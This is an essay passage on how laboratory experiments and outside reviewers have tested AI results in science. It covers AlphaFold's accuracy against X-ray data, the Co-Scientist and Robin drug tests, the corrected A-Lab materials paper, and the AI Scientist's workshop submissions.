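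DeepMind also tested AlphaFold on proteins beyond the CASP targets. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports results for 3,144 protein chains that entered the Protein Data Bank after DeepMind had collected its training data, excluding chains with close relatives in that data. The median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms, compared with 0.96 in CASP14. The CASP14 figure is for separate domains, while the later one is for whole chains, where a wrong angle between two domains also counts as an error. DeepMind designed and ran this test itself, but anyone with the code could now repeat it.

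A week later, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), a public research institute, opened the AlphaFold Protein Structure Database. It began with about 365,000 predictions, including nearly all human proteins, and had more than 200 million by July 2022. Before the database opened, decades of experiments had covered 17 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021).

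The database made it much easier to test doubts about AlphaFold. A laboratory that had just measured a structure could look up AlphaFold's prediction and compare the two that afternoon, whereas Latour's imaginary visitor had to build a rival laboratory to go on disputing the professor's sample. If the laboratory had not yet published its structure, the comparison was in effect a small CASP on the protein it knew best.

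### The confidence score

Each prediction in the database comes with an estimate of its accuracy. After AlphaFold2 produces a structure, a small additional network gives every amino acid a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. This score predicts the result of the local distance difference test (lDDT), a standard measure of how well a model reproduces the distances between nearby atoms in the real structure.

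Jumper and colleagues compared the predicted and actual scores for 10,795 chains. The line that best fitted the results was

actual score = 0.997 × predicted score − 1.17

so chains with a predicted score of 90 had an actual score of about 88.6 on average. The correlation was 0.76. The score is therefore about right on average, but individual proteins can turn out noticeably better or worse than predicted.

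By convention, a score above 90 means very high confidence, and biologists treat positions that score below 70 as unreliable. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), a review by Google DeepMind staff, notes that low scores often mark stretches of protein that have no fixed shape, and that AlphaFold has become one of the best tools for finding them.

The pLDDT score measures confidence only in local structure. AlphaFold may predict two domains correctly but put them together at the wrong angle, and every amino acid could still score well. To judge how two domains fit together, a user also needs the predicted aligned error, which estimates how reliable the positions of each pair of amino acids are relative to each other.

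Only 36 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins have a confidence score above 90, and 42 per cent score below 70. AlphaFold had predicted the structures of nearly all human proteins, as claimed, but much of what it predicted was marked as low-confidence. These warnings probably helped its reputation, because a user who found a bad prediction in a low-scoring region had no reason to feel misled. Errors in high-scoring regions were more serious, and finding them required experimental data.

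### The comparison with crystallographic data

The most thorough check was *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, *Nature Methods*, 2023). Most earlier checks had compared predictions with the models in the Protein Data Bank. But those models are themselves interpretations of data, and CASP14 had revealed cases where the experimenters were wrong. Some scientists had suggested that AlphaFold's predictions might often be more accurate than the models.

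Crystallographers turn X-ray measurements into an electron density map, which shows where the electrons are in the crystal, and then build a model of the protein to fit the map. Terwilliger and colleagues recalculated the maps from existing measurements, starting from AlphaFold's predictions and without using the published models. Any bias left in the maps should therefore have favoured AlphaFold.

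They took every suitable structure from December 2021 to May 2022 that the original laboratories had solved by a method generally reserved for difficult cases. Of these 215 structures, they kept the 102 with the best maps. Because proteins are flexible, two good experiments can also differ, so they measured how much by comparing 926 pairs of structures in which the same protein had formed two different kinds of crystal.

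The published models fitted the maps much better than the predictions did, averaging 0.86 against 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the gap came from predictions that were correct piece by piece but slightly bent overall. When the team corrected for the bending, the predictions' average rose only to 0.67.

The errors depended heavily on the confidence score:

| Confidence score (pLDDT) | Median error (ångströms) | Share of amino acids more than 2 ångströms out |
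|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Same protein in two kinds of crystal | 0.3 | 5% |

Even among AlphaFold's most confident predictions, typical errors were twice as large as the difference between two crystal structures of the same protein, and one amino acid in ten was badly out of place.

The team also looked at the side chains, the parts of each amino acid that stick out from the backbone and often do the protein's chemical work. Outside low-confidence regions, 20 per cent of the predicted side chains pointed in a different direction from those in the published model, and 7 per cent were clearly incompatible with the X-ray data. For the pairs of crystals, the figures were 6 and 2 per cent. Papers on the structures had singled out 733 amino acids for discussion, and AlphaFold's side chains were incompatible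 with the data for 53 of them, or 7 per cent, the same rate as among all the side chains compared.

Terwilliger and colleagues concluded that biologists should treat the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and confirm the details by experiment. Their figures support this well, and may even overstate AlphaFold's accuracy, since 86 per cent of the amino acids in their sample had confidence scores above 90. However, the sample is small, and a prediction that disagrees with the crystal may occasionally show a shape that the protein takes elsewhere, such as in a cell.

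The paper's authors develop Phenix, a program that crystallographers use to work out structures from experimental data, so a reader could suspect them of defending their trade. But Phenix already had tools for using AlphaFold's predictions, and two of the authors, Randy Read and Paul Adams, had also worked on the RoseTTAFold paper. DeepMind's own figures were also consistent with the paper's findings. The company had estimated that between 7 and 30 per cent of side chains would be substantially wrong, depending on the confidence score.

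Berkeley Lab's *When is AI alone adequate for answering scientific questions?*, a news article about the study, makes the result sound a little worse than the paper does. It quotes Terwilliger as saying that about 10 per cent of the highest-confidence "predictions" have very substantial errors. The paper's 10 per cent refers to amino acids, but a reader of the article could easily take it to mean whole proteins. Adams says in the article that the predictions are very useful for comparing the overall shapes of proteins to study evolution, but that designing a drug to fit a particular pocket requires experimental data.

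Other laboratories have since found more specific weaknesses. Makhatadze, a researcher at RPI, found that current AI predictors mishandle amino acids that can carry an electric charge and sometimes produce physically impossible structures (RPI, 2026). AlphaFold also tends to give a single shape for a protein that has several. ISTA's *Toward Experiment-Guided AlphaFold* (2026) describes a method that addresses this by feeding experimental data into the prediction, so that biologists use experiments to guide the prediction as well as to check it.

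### Stated trust and actual use

Biologists use AlphaFold a great deal, but few say they would rely on it alone. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein have studied both what biologists do with it and what they say about it. Their April 2026 working paper, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, covers only what biologists do. A later version adds a survey, which the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project's *What Was AlphaFold?* quotes at length. The project belongs to the North Carolina branch of a professors' association and is hostile to most uses of AI.

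Structural biologists were asked, "Do you trust AlphaFold2 or other protein structure predictions enough to skip experimental validation?" Of those who responded, 29 per cent answered never, 42 per cent usually not, and 6 per cent always or most of the time. The project reports that only 6 per cent usually or always trust AlphaFold's results, but the question was specifically about skipping validation. A biologist could think AlphaFold right nine times out of ten and still answer "usually not", which would be sensible for anyone who had read Terwilliger and colleagues. Structural biologists also make their living from experimental validation, so they may be inclined to think it necessary.

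Biologists' behaviour fits the survey. Hill and Stein counted the structures that laboratories deposited in the Protein Data Bank between 2017 and early 2024 and found no decline after AlphaFold's release. By the end of the period, over 60 per cent of new deposits used data collected after the release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* kept publishing such structures at about the same rate. Laboratories were still paying for experiments on questions that AlphaFold had supposedly answered, even though a single structure can cost $100,000 or more.

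By contrast, a study by the Innovation Growth Lab (2025) linked AlphaFold2 to 45 to 49 per cent more submissions of experimental structures, according to seongokryu's blog post *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*. Both findings could be right if the groups that adopted AlphaFold sped up while the total number of submissions hardly changed. But it is hard to know how much of the difference AlphaFold caused, because Hill and Stein cite evidence that the most productive structural biologists were the most likely to adopt it.

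Experimenters did change how they worked. Before 2021, crystallographers who used molecular replacement usually started from the measured structure of a similar protein. When a protein's sequence was unlike that of any measured protein, they used the technique just under half the time. That share rose by 21 percentage points after AlphaFold's release. By the end of the period, more than half of the starting models they named for such proteins were AlphaFold predictions.

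This heavy use is compatible with the low trust in the survey, because crystallographers can try a prediction in molecular replacement without trusting it first. If the model is badly wrong, it will not fit the X-ray data and they will get no structure.

Biologists in other fields use AlphaFold's predictions to decide what to test. Andrea Pauli's group knew that a protein called Bouncer, on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's structure for another protein, Tmem81, led them to suspect that three sperm proteins join together and bind to Bouncer. The group confirmed this in the laboratory before publishing.

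Hill and Stein looked for the same effect across biology. They compared proteins whose structures nobody had measured before AlphaFold with proteins whose structures were already known, for which a prediction added little. Research on the unmeasured proteins grew by 16 to 25 per cent relative to the others, and by 35 to 40 per cent by 2024. Early drug research did not shift similarly, although the estimate is imprecise. Hill and Stein suggest that a structure alone is not enough to start a drug project, because researchers must first find out what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease.

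Biologists may also trust AlphaFold more than the survey suggests. Hill and Stein cite a study by Qian (2026), which found that within narrow classes of protein, structural biologists have moved away from those that AlphaFold predicts very well. Biologists who never start an experiment because the prediction looks good enough have skipped validation, whatever they might say in a survey. Hill and Stein see little of this in the field as a whole, where the average confidence score of the proteins that laboratories chose to measure fell by only one point.

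### Sponsors and prizes

AlphaFold had powerful sponsors throughout this period. DeepMind paid for the computing, gave the predictions away and publicised them heavily. CASP's organisers had publicly announced the result. EMBL-EBI hosted the database, and its staff co-wrote the paper on human proteins, so biologists came across AlphaFold through a public institute as well as a subsidiary of Google.

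The sponsors also supplied much of the evidence of success. Kovalevskiy and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, count 1.34 million visitors to the database from more than 190 countries, and about 850 Protein Data Bank entries by January 2023 whose accompanying papers used AlphaFold. The visitor count reflects curiosity as much as acceptance, so the entries are better evidence. Hill and Stein, who work at universities, found the same trend in the Protein Data Bank, although they thank one of the Google DeepMind authors for comments on their paper.

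In 2023 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind received the Lasker Award, one of the leading prizes in medical research, for AlphaFold. In *Starting at Go* (*PNAS*, 2023), Rothman called the work an extraordinary achievement but stressed that it relied on decades of measured structures and on other people's statistical methods. A year later Hassabis and Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker (*Protein Design's AI Revolution*, GEN). The prizes settled who would get the credit, but they can hardly explain why biologists adopted AlphaFold, since by then the AlphaFold paper already had thousands of citations and crystallographers were routinely using the predictions.

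Publicity may have reduced trust in AlphaFold. In the Biophysical Society's *What Is the Post-AlphaFold Era?* (2026), a blogger sorts the attitudes of speakers at the society's annual meeting into three groups, one of which is "Don't trust it". The blogger sympathises with this group because the media had told everyone the problem was solved, and "that hype was never going to be true".

### "Gamified" and "openwashed"

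In *And the winner is…Alphafold!*, Hocquet, Wieber and Carrier (2025), three scholars of science and technology, attribute AlphaFold's success to a way of doing science that they call "solutionist, openwashed, gamified and epistemically suited to contests". By "gamified" they mean that the field had come to value winning competitions, which suited a company that had made its name by beating a champion at the board game Go. They argue that no university group can match Google's computing power and staff in such a contest. "Openwashed" means that a company advertises its openness while withholding what is commercially valuable. In their view, Google used the Protein Data Bank, which scientists had built and shared for decades, to open a drug discovery market for its sister company Isomorphic Labs.

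The complaint about contests is weaker than it sounds. CASP had been running for more than twenty years before DeepMind entered, as Hocquet and colleagues acknowledge, and its founders wanted to stop predictors from fooling themselves. Much of the later evidence also came from outside contests, such as X-ray data from proteins that laboratories had struggled with for years. How well a model fits those data does not depend on whether its makers won a contest. RoseTTAFold also suggests that universities were less helpless than the critics imply, although Baker's group needed DeepMind's ideas and still did not fully catch up.

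John Trant, a molecular scientist quoted by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, refuses to use AlphaFold's structures in drug design because he cannot trace how the program reached them. He argues that good science needs a "chain of custody of why". Crystallographers can do without one because their data will expose a bad model. Trant's objection matters more when researchers use a prediction in further calculations without first testing it by experiment. Open code only partly answers the objection, because researchers can run and inspect the program without learning why it put an atom in a certain place.

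The charge of openwashing fits AlphaFold2 poorly, because DeepMind released its code and hundreds of thousands of predictions within eight months of the contest, and the independent checks depended on them. The charge fits its successor, AlphaFold3, much better. AlphaFold3 also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. When *Nature* published the AlphaFold3 paper in May 2024, DeepMind did not release the code. It offered a website where scientists could run a limited number of predictions for non-commercial purposes, but at first they could not choose their own small molecules. Outsiders therefore could not properly test the claim that mattered most for drug discovery.

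Scientists protested in an open letter that others could not check or build on the AlphaFold3 work because the paper came without code. DeepMind promised to release the code within six months, and did so in November 2024. Academic researchers could now run the program, though they had to apply to DeepMind for the trained parameters it needs to make predictions. The licence excluded commercial use, which kept out drug companies. These companies compete with Isomorphic Labs and hold large private collections of structures well suited to testing AlphaFold3.

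## How laboratory work confirms or overturns AI results

Crystallographers could check AlphaFold's predictions with relatively little extra work because they were already measuring protein structures. Most AI proposals are not covered by a contest like CASP, and no laboratory is already planning to measure the answer. To test a language model's suggestion that a glaucoma drug might treat a different eye disease, somebody has to buy the drug, grow the cells and run the experiment.

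An AI system usually produces more proposals than anyone can test, so a human group picks a few and runs the experiments. An experiment can be an impartial test, since a drug has the same effect on a cell whoever thought of using it. But people choose which proposals to test, decide what counts as success and vouch for the result by publishing it under their own names.

### A blind test with one target

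Google first presented Co-Scientist, a group of programs built on its Gemini language model, in February 2025. A scientist types in a research goal. Some programs search the literature and write hypotheses, and others criticise those hypotheses. Another program compares the hypotheses in pairs and gives each a rating, like the Elo ratings of chess players. The system then rewrites the best ones and compares them again.

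A high rating from the system's own judge does not show that a hypothesis is true. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that a new hypothesis can take decades to validate. They avoided the wait by giving the system a question whose answer one laboratory had already found but not published. According to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Google approached the microbiologist José Penadés's group, which decided to set a question from its own recent work.

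The question was about cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They travel much like phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to certain kinds of bacteria. A cf-PICI makes its own shell but needs a phage's tail. The group wanted to know how cf-PICIs had spread to several bacterial species. Its experiments showed that cf-PICI shells can attach to the tails of many different phages, which gives cf-PICIs access to different bacteria.

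Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) report in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* that the system reached the same explanation in two days with only minimal background information. The system ranked this hypothesis first, so nobody had to search a long list for a match.

This resembled a very small CASP in that the answer was unpublished, so the system could not look it up. But there was only one target, and the people who chose it and wrote the question already knew the answer, which could have influenced their wording. No equivalent of GDT_TS measured how close the match was, and no published rule defined a miss. One success under these conditions shows that the system can produce a correct hypothesis, but not how often it does.

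Critics objected that earlier papers had nearly revealed the answer. The system had access to a 2023 paper from Penadés's group about how these elements take tails from phages. Penadés has agreed that all the pieces had already been published separately, but he credits the system with putting them together.

The best reply is that the researchers behind the 2023 paper had the same hints and still needed years to find the answer. At the time, they thought a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, and they discovered later that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have found the answer by overlooking the assumption that had held the researchers back. Its success would then be partly luck, although a system that ignores specialists' assumptions could sometimes be useful for that reason.

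The press coverage made the comparison look more dramatic than it was. Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* compares two days of computing with ten years of research, but the ten years included the experiments that give biologists reason to believe the explanation. Without those experiments, Co-Scientist's top hypothesis would have been plausible but untested.

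### Drugs for leukaemia and for an eye disease

Google also tried Co-Scientist on unanswered questions. In one project, the system looked for approved drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of its 30 top-ranked candidates to test in the laboratory. Three inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish, and the other two had little or no effect.

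Some of these candidates already had evidence behind them. One of the successes, binimetinib, had even been through a clinical trial in patients with advanced leukaemia, where it had only limited effect by itself. Gottweis and colleagues therefore asked the system for candidates with no earlier preclinical evidence against the disease. Experts picked three of these, and one, a compound called KIRA6, was active. The usual measure is the concentration that halves the cells' viability, so a lower number means a stronger effect:

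| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

The paper emphasises the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the control cells, TK6. But KIRA6 harmed the control cells at lower doses than it harmed the other leukaemia cells, HL-60 and MOLM-13. KIRA6 may still be a useful lead for leukaemias that resemble KG-1a, as the paper suggests, but the result is narrower than "active against leukaemia" implies. A caption in the paper states that laboratory experiments verified all of Co-Scientist's hypotheses, which is hard to reconcile with the four drugs that did little or nothing.

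*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, used its system Robin to search for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, then proposed and ranked ten disease mechanisms. It selected the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina that swallow and digest worn-out material from the light-sensing cells. Robin suggested looking for drugs that make these cells swallow more, and a cell test to measure the effect. After reviewing about 400 more papers, it proposed and ranked 30 drugs.

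The researchers tested the top five drugs. Robin had suggested feeding the cells labelled fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads, which were easier to get. They uploaded the measurements with instructions for analysing them, and Robin's data-analysis program, Finch, found that the compound Y-27632 made the cells swallow more beads. Robin then proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. Ripasudil, which belongs to the same class as Y-27632 and is approved in Japan to treat glaucoma, worked best.

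Cells treated with ripasudil swallowed 7.5 times as much as untreated cells in Finch's analysis of the experiment, and 1.75 times as much in a human analysis. The main text gives the smaller figure only in parentheses and does not explain the gap. It may be partly because an analyst has to decide which cells to count, and Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that such choices vary between people and between runs of Finch. Both analyses showed an effect, but anyone deciding whether to spend money on the drug would want to know which figure was right.

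The abstract of *Robin* claims "a novel treatment" for the disease, but the experiments showed only that a drug makes cultured cells swallow more plastic beads, which is a reason to test it further. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns against this kind of overstatement, in which people mistake a hypothesis ready for testing for a broader discovery. The body of the *Robin* paper is clearer than the abstract about how much the system relied on earlier work. The literature search had turned up one paper in which Y-27632 already improved swallowing in human cells.

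### Nature's papers of May 2026

On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on both systems, two months after publishing one on the AI Scientist. By then the developers were describing their systems more modestly. In 2025 FutureHouse had presented Robin as the first system to fully automate "the key intellectual steps of the scientific process". According to Nature Asia's press summary, both teams now stress collaboration, with a scientist always involved, and any treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

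*Nature* published an editorial alongside the papers titled "Why AI cannot do good science without humans". The two papers support that claim, at least for these systems, because people chose the diseases, ran the assays and, in Google's case, selected the drugs. According to Nature's summary of the issue, the systems relied on models from early 2025 or before, such as Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7, so the papers are a poor guide to what later models can do without help. A researcher's blog post, Switzerland Omics' *AI as a horizontal layer* (2026), discusses the two papers together with one on a third system, ERA, and describes what they have in common as "workflow compression". That description seems fair, because the systems sped up the reading, planning and analysis but did not change the laboratory test.

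Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts confirmed Finch's conclusions. Judging by the 2025 figures, they confirmed the direction of ripasudil's effect but not its size. On the day the article presenting the evidence was published, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that it would open Co-Scientist to individual researchers, so the article also helped to launch a product.

### The A-Lab: publication, challenge and correction

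*Nature* had already published one AI result whose main claim did not hold up when outside researchers checked it. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. Researchers give it a list of compounds calculated to be stable. Models trained on the scientific literature propose recipes, and robots mix and heat the ingredients. If a recipe fails, the software suggests another. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 "novel" compounds in 17 days.

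The A-Lab also automatically assessed whether its syntheses had worked. It shone X-rays at each powder and recorded the diffraction pattern, which depends on how the atoms in the crystals are arranged. Software then identified the compounds and checked them by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a proposed crystal structure until its calculated diffraction pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. If the target compound seemed to make up more than half of the sample, the software stopped looking for a better recipe.

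The paper had passed peer review, but within days of publication Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, criticised its X-ray analysis on the social network X. According to Chemistry World (2024), Leslie Schoop of Princeton University saw the posts and offered to work with him on a full analysis. They and their colleagues checked all 43 compounds the paper claimed, including two that had needed human help. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that none of the compounds was new.

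They looked most closely at the 36 samples in which the target supposedly made up more than half of the powder, and found at least one of four errors in 35 of them:

- In 18 cases the calculated pattern fitted the measured one very badly, often missing strong peaks.
- In 8 cases the team had fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted.
- In 24 cases the predicted compound was an ordered version of a known disordered one, and nothing showed that the A-Lab had made the ordered version.
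- In 3 cases the compound was correctly identified but already known.

The most common problem concerned how atoms are ordered in a crystal. In many crystals, two elements share the same set of positions at random, as sodium and potassium do in a mixture of their chlorides. Standard calculations cannot easily represent this, so databases of predicted materials give each element its own positions. The predicted structure then looks like a new compound, although chemists may have known the random version for decades. If the two elements have similar numbers of electrons, chemists can hardly tell the versions apart with X-rays. Five of the A-Lab's products were probably variants of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

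Leeman and colleagues also criticised the reasoning behind the identifications. A good match between the target and the pattern is not enough, because known compounds might match the pattern just as well, and a chemist should rule those out first. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, which weakened their own refinements, and they did not claim that their fits were definitive.

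Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with further data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a human could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". He also objected that Palgrave's work had not been peer reviewed and said it contained several errors. The journal *PRX Energy* published the critique in March 2024, after peer review.

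*Nature* did not publish its correction until 2026, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they reanalysed the patterns by hand and that peer reviewers checked the work. They upheld 36 of 40 successes, called the other four inconclusive, and dropped one more compound because the training data had included it by mistake. The correction lowered the claimed success rate from 71 to 63 per cent. It also removed "novel" from the paper's title, which the team says had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science".

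That explanation is only partly convincing. The original paper defined its targets as new to the laboratory's algorithms, but it also stated that, as far as the authors knew, 52 of the 58 had never been reported as made before, which is a claim about science as a whole. The amended version, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

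The correction and the critique conflict less than it appears from their numbers. The two figures of 36 refer to different sets of compounds. The amended paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produced either the ordered compound or a partly disordered version, so a variant of Naples yellow can count as a success even though the critics regard it as an old pigment. The two sides still disagree about some of the bad fits. The A-Lab team, which had the advantage of the original data, found that only the target gave a satisfactory match. The critics prevailed on novelty, which had made the paper famous, but the claim that the robots could make most of the compounds on a list survived.

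The A-Lab's original evaluation resembled Blondlot's demonstrations of N-rays, because the people making the claim had also designed the check. Outsiders could challenge it only because the team had published its diffraction patterns. Some later projects have included human checks from the start. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) rechecked all its patterns by hand after the automated analysis. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026) had a diffraction specialist check every result against alternative explanations, as Leeman and colleagues had recommended. But its team keeps the target materials secret and has published only an example of its fits, so an outsider could not check its results as Palgrave checked the A-Lab's.

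### More hypotheses than tests

AI systems can produce proposals much faster than laboratories can carefully test them. Google DeepMind's GNoME database lists up to 2.2 million predicted crystals. A laboratory working at the A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days would need about 1,800 years to attempt them all.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay that draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question facing policymakers and research funders. An AI developer has little reason to exaggerate a problem that its products may be making worse.

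When tests are scarce, whoever chooses what to test decides which ideas have a chance of acceptance. A laboratory that can run five tests can try one in six of 30 proposals, but only one in 60 of 300. The rest remain untested, and other scientists will probably never hear of them. The choice may have little to do with which proposals are most likely to be true. The A-Lab's researchers cut a list of 146 stable compounds to 57 by keeping those whose ingredients they could easily get. Google could interest a leading microbiology group in its system's hypothesis, while a student with the same software might find nobody willing to run the experiment.

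The experts who choose which of an AI system's proposals to test also affect how good the system appears to be. Suppose six of a system's 30 proposed drugs would work. Five drugs picked at random would include one success on average, but a skilled oncologist might pick five that include three. Readers would then see a success rate of 60 per cent for a system whose real rate was 20 per cent. Nobody knows how many of Co-Scientist's 30 leukaemia candidates would have worked, so its three successes out of five reflect both the system's proposals and the oncologists' choices.

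If researchers let the AI system choose what to test, as FutureHouse largely did when it tested Robin's top five, the choice depends on the system's ranking program and the people who designed it. There is little evidence yet that such rankings are reliable. Specialists ranked proposals from Co-Scientist and three other AI models on 11 research problems, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would have given each system an average of 2.5.

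A laboratory could measure the effect of selection by testing a few randomly chosen proposals alongside the ones its experts or the software preferred. It would also have to publish the failures, and according to Clinical Laboratory International, both *Nature* papers call for better access to negative results. But most of the random picks would probably fail, and each would take the place of a test on a more promising idea.

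## The AI Scientist's papers in workshop peer review

The AI Scientist works in machine learning, where most experiments are computer programs, so it can propose a study, carry it out and write it up within a day, without waiting for a laboratory. People still have to decide whether the paper is any good. In 2025 the developers submitted three papers written by the system to a scientific workshop, where reviewers judged them. In 2026 *Nature* published a paper that the human developers had written about the system, after its own referees reviewed it. Press reports often confuse the two events.

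### From a topic to a paper

The AI Scientist is a chain of programs that use existing language models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes how it works. The user supplies a broad topic. A language model proposes research ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan of experiments, and searches a database of scientific papers to discard ideas too close to published work.

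The system then writes and runs the code for the experiments. It keeps a branching tree of attempts instead of following a single plan. If a version of the code crashes, the system tries to repair it. If the code runs, the system tries variations, and a language model picks the most promising one to develop further. There are four stages: getting a basic version to run, tuning its settings, carrying out the main study, and removing parts one at a time to see which of them matter. Finally, a model writes the paper from the system's notes and graphs, adds references and revises the text. The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15. (A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, scores the finished papers.)

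### The agreement with the workshop

The developers, from Sakana AI, the University of British Columbia (UBC), the Vector Institute in Toronto and the University of Oxford, wanted human reviewers to judge the system's papers as they would judge anyone else's. They first got permission from the leaders of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three main machine-learning conferences, and from the organisers of an ICLR workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better". The workshop invites papers on the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that did not work. An ethics board at UBC also approved the study, in which the reviewers were the human participants.

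Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) explains that the team and the organisers settled on three papers to avoid overburdening the reviewers. They also agreed in advance that the team would withdraw any paper that did well enough to be accepted, because scientists had not yet decided whether to publish AI-generated papers alongside human research.

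The workshop reviewed 43 papers, including these three. The reviewers knew that some were AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could decline to review any paper that might be AI-generated. *The AI Scientist-v2*, the team's technical report (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), adds that the reviewers learned about the experiment itself only after they had finished reviewing.

### Three manuscripts out of 37

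Nobody on the team edited the ideas, code or text of the three papers. But team members decided at every stage which of the system's outputs to keep. The supplement to Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, a longer version of the *Nature* paper, gives the numbers:

| Submitted paper | Ideas | Attempts at the experiments | Manuscripts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
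| Compositional regularisation | 25 (shared with the next paper) | 8 | 24 | Above the bar |
| Label noise | 25 (the same ones) | 6 | 7 | Below the bar |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below the bar |

The team chose three papers from 161 ideas, 30 attempts at experiments and 37 manuscripts. The 2025 report gave the number of ideas as about forty, in two batches of roughly twenty. The difference is in the second batch, which covered practical uses of deep learning. For this batch, the team rewrote the instructions to steer the system towards fields such as agriculture and public health, and chose several real-world datasets. The team then picked the one idea out of 136 that suited its pest detection data.

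The team's accounts of how it chose the manuscripts differ as well. Lu and colleagues list three criteria that seem almost mechanical: the idea had to fit the workshop, the code had to implement it and run without errors, and the formatting had to be correct. In 2025 Sakana AI said that the team had submitted what it thought were the "top 3", taking quality and diversity into account. According to that year's technical report, the team chose the best manuscript for each idea after "careful inspection of its overall coherence and scientific quality". These earlier descriptions suggest that the researchers used considerable scientific judgement.

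The formatting check was meant to catch missing references, but the label noise paper went to the reviewers with question marks in place of the citations for its three datasets.

The team argues that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same papers, along with many others and at greater cost. That is true, and it supports the claim that the system can write such a paper without human editing. But it does not show how good the system's papers usually are, because nobody outside the team reviewed the other 34 manuscripts. The team chose the paper that succeeded from 24 drafts, and the other two from seven and six. This is the pattern one would expect if the selection mattered, though with only three papers it could easily be a coincidence.

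### The scores and the missing decision

The paper on compositional regularisation received scores of 6, 7 and 6 from its three reviewers, an average of 6.33. On the workshop's scale, a 6 means marginally above the acceptance threshold and a 7 means a good paper that should be accepted. This average put the paper in roughly the top 45 per cent of submissions. The other two papers fell below the acceptance threshold.

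The organisers would normally then carry out a meta-review, in which they weigh the reviews and decide whether to accept the paper. They skipped this step because they knew the team would withdraw the paper. Sakana AI acknowledged in 2025 that the organisers could in theory have rejected it. According to Lu and colleagues, the organisers said they would "in all likelihood" have accepted it.

The organisers were well placed to say what they would have decided, and the scores make their answer easy to believe, but they never had to make the decision. The *Nature* abstract states accurately that the manuscript "passed the first round of peer review", while a table in the supplement lists it as "Accepted". Sakana AI called it a "publication" in the headline of its 2025 announcement, although the workshop never published it.

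The workshop accepted 70 per cent of its submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main ICLR conference. Workshops normally accept a larger share because they exist partly so that researchers can discuss preliminary work. The team reviewed its own three papers and concluded that one was good enough for the workshop and none for the main conference. It gave the successful paper 5 out of 10 as a workshop submission and 4 as a conference submission.

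### Errors in the successful paper

The successful paper is about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A child who has learned to add and multiply can work out 7 × 3 without having seen that particular sum, but neural networks often struggle with such new combinations. The AI Scientist proposed to help a network by changing how it trains. Training normally reduces a single quantity, the error in the network's answers. The system added a penalty:

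total loss = error + λ × penalty

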